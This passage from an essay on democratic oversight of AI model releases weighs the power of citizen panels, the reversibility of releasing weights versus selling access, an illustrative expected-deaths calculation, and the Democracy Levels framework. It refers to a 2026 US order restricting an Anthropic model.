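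Officials can put similar pressure on a company. After June's order against Anthropic, the Center for American Progress called the American testing framework voluntary "in name only." According to Lawfare, the order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. A developer that knows officials can restrict access to its models may treat a panel's advice as binding if the officials seem to agree with it.

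One way to tell who is deciding is to ask whether the minister would also have followed the panel if it had seen the same evidence and voted 90 to 60 for release. If so, the panel has made the decision. The objection about representation then applies almost as strongly as it does to a veto, and the one about authorisation applies at least partly, since voters chose the minister to use judgement. But the minister is still accountable, because the minister signed the order and voters can remove the minister for it. South Korea's president was in this position when he promised to follow the panel on the two reactors.

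### Mistakes that can and cannot be undone

The panel can lift a mistaken veto but cannot recall weights that a developer has published. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, it can withdraw the model, though users will keep any instructions they have already copied.

Anthropic's experience in June shows that withdrawal can be quick. The US government's order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But withdrawing a popular model is harder than never releasing it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic's objection that a "narrow potential jailbreak", meaning a limited way around the model's safeguards, did not justify recalling a product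 that hundreds of millions of people could use. That objection becomes stronger as more people depend on a model, so a release that is easy to reverse at first may become hard to reverse within weeks.

In an August talk, transcribed in SayIt's *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026), Audrey Tang recommends experimenting freely when a step is reversible, and adding tests, accountability and institutional limits when it is not.

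A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the model could help an attacker order dangerous DNA, and that suppliers will finish installing checks that prevent this in six months. Until then, releasing the weights carries a 2% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, an average loss of 200 lives. Waiting six months would delay a vaccine and cost 150 lives. In general, waiting saves more lives than it costs if

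*p* × *H* × (1 − *r*) > *D*,

where *p* is the chance of an attack, *H* is the number of deaths it would cause, *r* is the share of those deaths that withdrawing the model would prevent, and *D* is the number of deaths from waiting. For published weights, *r* is zero, and 200 is more than 150, so the panel should wait. If the developer sells access instead and could cut off an attacker in time to prevent half the deaths, the left side falls to 100, and the panel should allow the release. The test result is the same in both cases. A law that lets the panel approve one kind of release and refuse the other would therefore be better than one that asks only for a yes or no.

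The comparison leaves out who dies. Some members might give more weight to deaths the release causes than to deaths a vaccine would have prevented. A panel is reasonably well placed to make that value judgement, but members need to see both numbers first.

### The cost of waiting, and rivals outside the rule

The people who lose from a delay are often hard to identify. Nobody knows which patients would have received the vaccine in time, so they can't testify, whereas a witness can describe an attack vividly. In June, some of the people who lost out were easier to identify. Chatham House notes that the American order covered cyber defenders in partner countries, so it kept the models from people who could have used them to protect computer systems.

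A delay can also send customers elsewhere. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could switch it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The source has an interest in looser rules, but the worry is plausible, and it would apply equally to a national panel with a veto.

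Now suppose that a foreign rival, which the panel has no power over, publishes a similar model two months into the six-month delay. If the danger is spread evenly over the six months, the delay now prevents only a third of the expected deaths, about 67 instead of 200. If vaccine researchers can use the rival's model, waiting is still better, though by less, because the number of lives lost by waiting also falls by two-thirds, from 150 to 50. Developers often argue that a rival's release makes waiting pointless. That argument works if the rival's model brings the danger without the benefit, for instance because it helps attackers but is no good for vaccine research. Waiting would then save about 67 lives and lose 150.

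A rule has an advantage over a veto here because it covers all domestic developers, while a veto stops only the one that reaches the panel first. Neither covers the foreign rival. In the invented case, the regulator hires the evaluators and parliament sets the threshold, so domestic competitors have more reason to trust the result than they would with the company-hired evaluators whom Landemore and Tang criticise. A foreign government might still suspect that the threshold was meant to protect the country's own companies.

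### Where the case falls on the Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to grade the panel's power. Its Democracy Levels measure how far a "unilateral authority", such as a company or a regulator, has handed a decision to a democratic process. The levels are modelled on those for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving a person has handed to the machine.

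They think the moral case for handing over a decision is stronger when the decision affects outsiders, those people cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. A release that might help someone make a virus seems to meet all three conditions. Their own examples include setting the safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

| Level | What the democratic process does | The invented case |
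|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The minister decides without a panel |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The panel gives an opinion, with or without a duty to respond |
| L2 | Makes a complete decision that takes effect unless the authority changes or rejects it in a way set out beforehand | The panel's refusal stands unless the minister overturns it on grounds listed in the law |
| L3 | Makes a decision that the authority cannot reject | The panel has a veto, but the minister chooses when to convene it |
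| L4 | Makes such decisions automatically whenever a set condition arises | The panel has a veto, and crossing the threshold convenes it |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes, within a system of checks and balances | Panels also decide which models go to a panel |

The veto in the invented case is at L4 because the panel convenes whenever parliament's threshold is met, so nobody can avoid a vote by declining to call one. Moving from L3 to L4 limits the authority's control over whether the public gets to decide at all, without giving any one decision more legal force. This matters for AI because companies have usually controlled the agenda in their own consultations, a weakness that DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* also points out.

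The levels also treat time differently from a scale of legal power. Ovadya and colleagues say a decision can be binding even if it expires after a fixed period. The six-month delay is binding while it lasts, and crossing the threshold convenes the panel, so the delay would be at L4 alongside the permanent veto. An opinion and a duty to respond are both at L1, although the duty forces a minister to defend the decision in public. A panel that wrote binding rules could be at L3 if a minister convened it once, or show some features of L5 if it changed the threshold that sends models to future panels.

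The framework covers promises separately, distinguishing whether an authority has committed to following a decision from whether it can bind itself legally or technically. One of its worked examples is an imaginary assembly of 100 people in the UK that spends 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion. The government promises to respond publicly and to carry out the recommendations it accepts as far as possible, but it doesn't have to accept any. A developer could similarly promise to obey the panel without a contract or charter that would stop it from breaking that promise.

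A body can also have a high level of power without being democratic. Ovadya and colleagues place the decisions of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at L4 and its advice on wider policy at L1, while noting that Meta did not design the board to represent the public. They grade the quality of a process separately, including how well it represents people, informs them and resists manipulation. By that standard, the panel in the invented case could have the right level of power and still be unfit to use it, for example if most of those who declined its invitations were the people most worried about AI.
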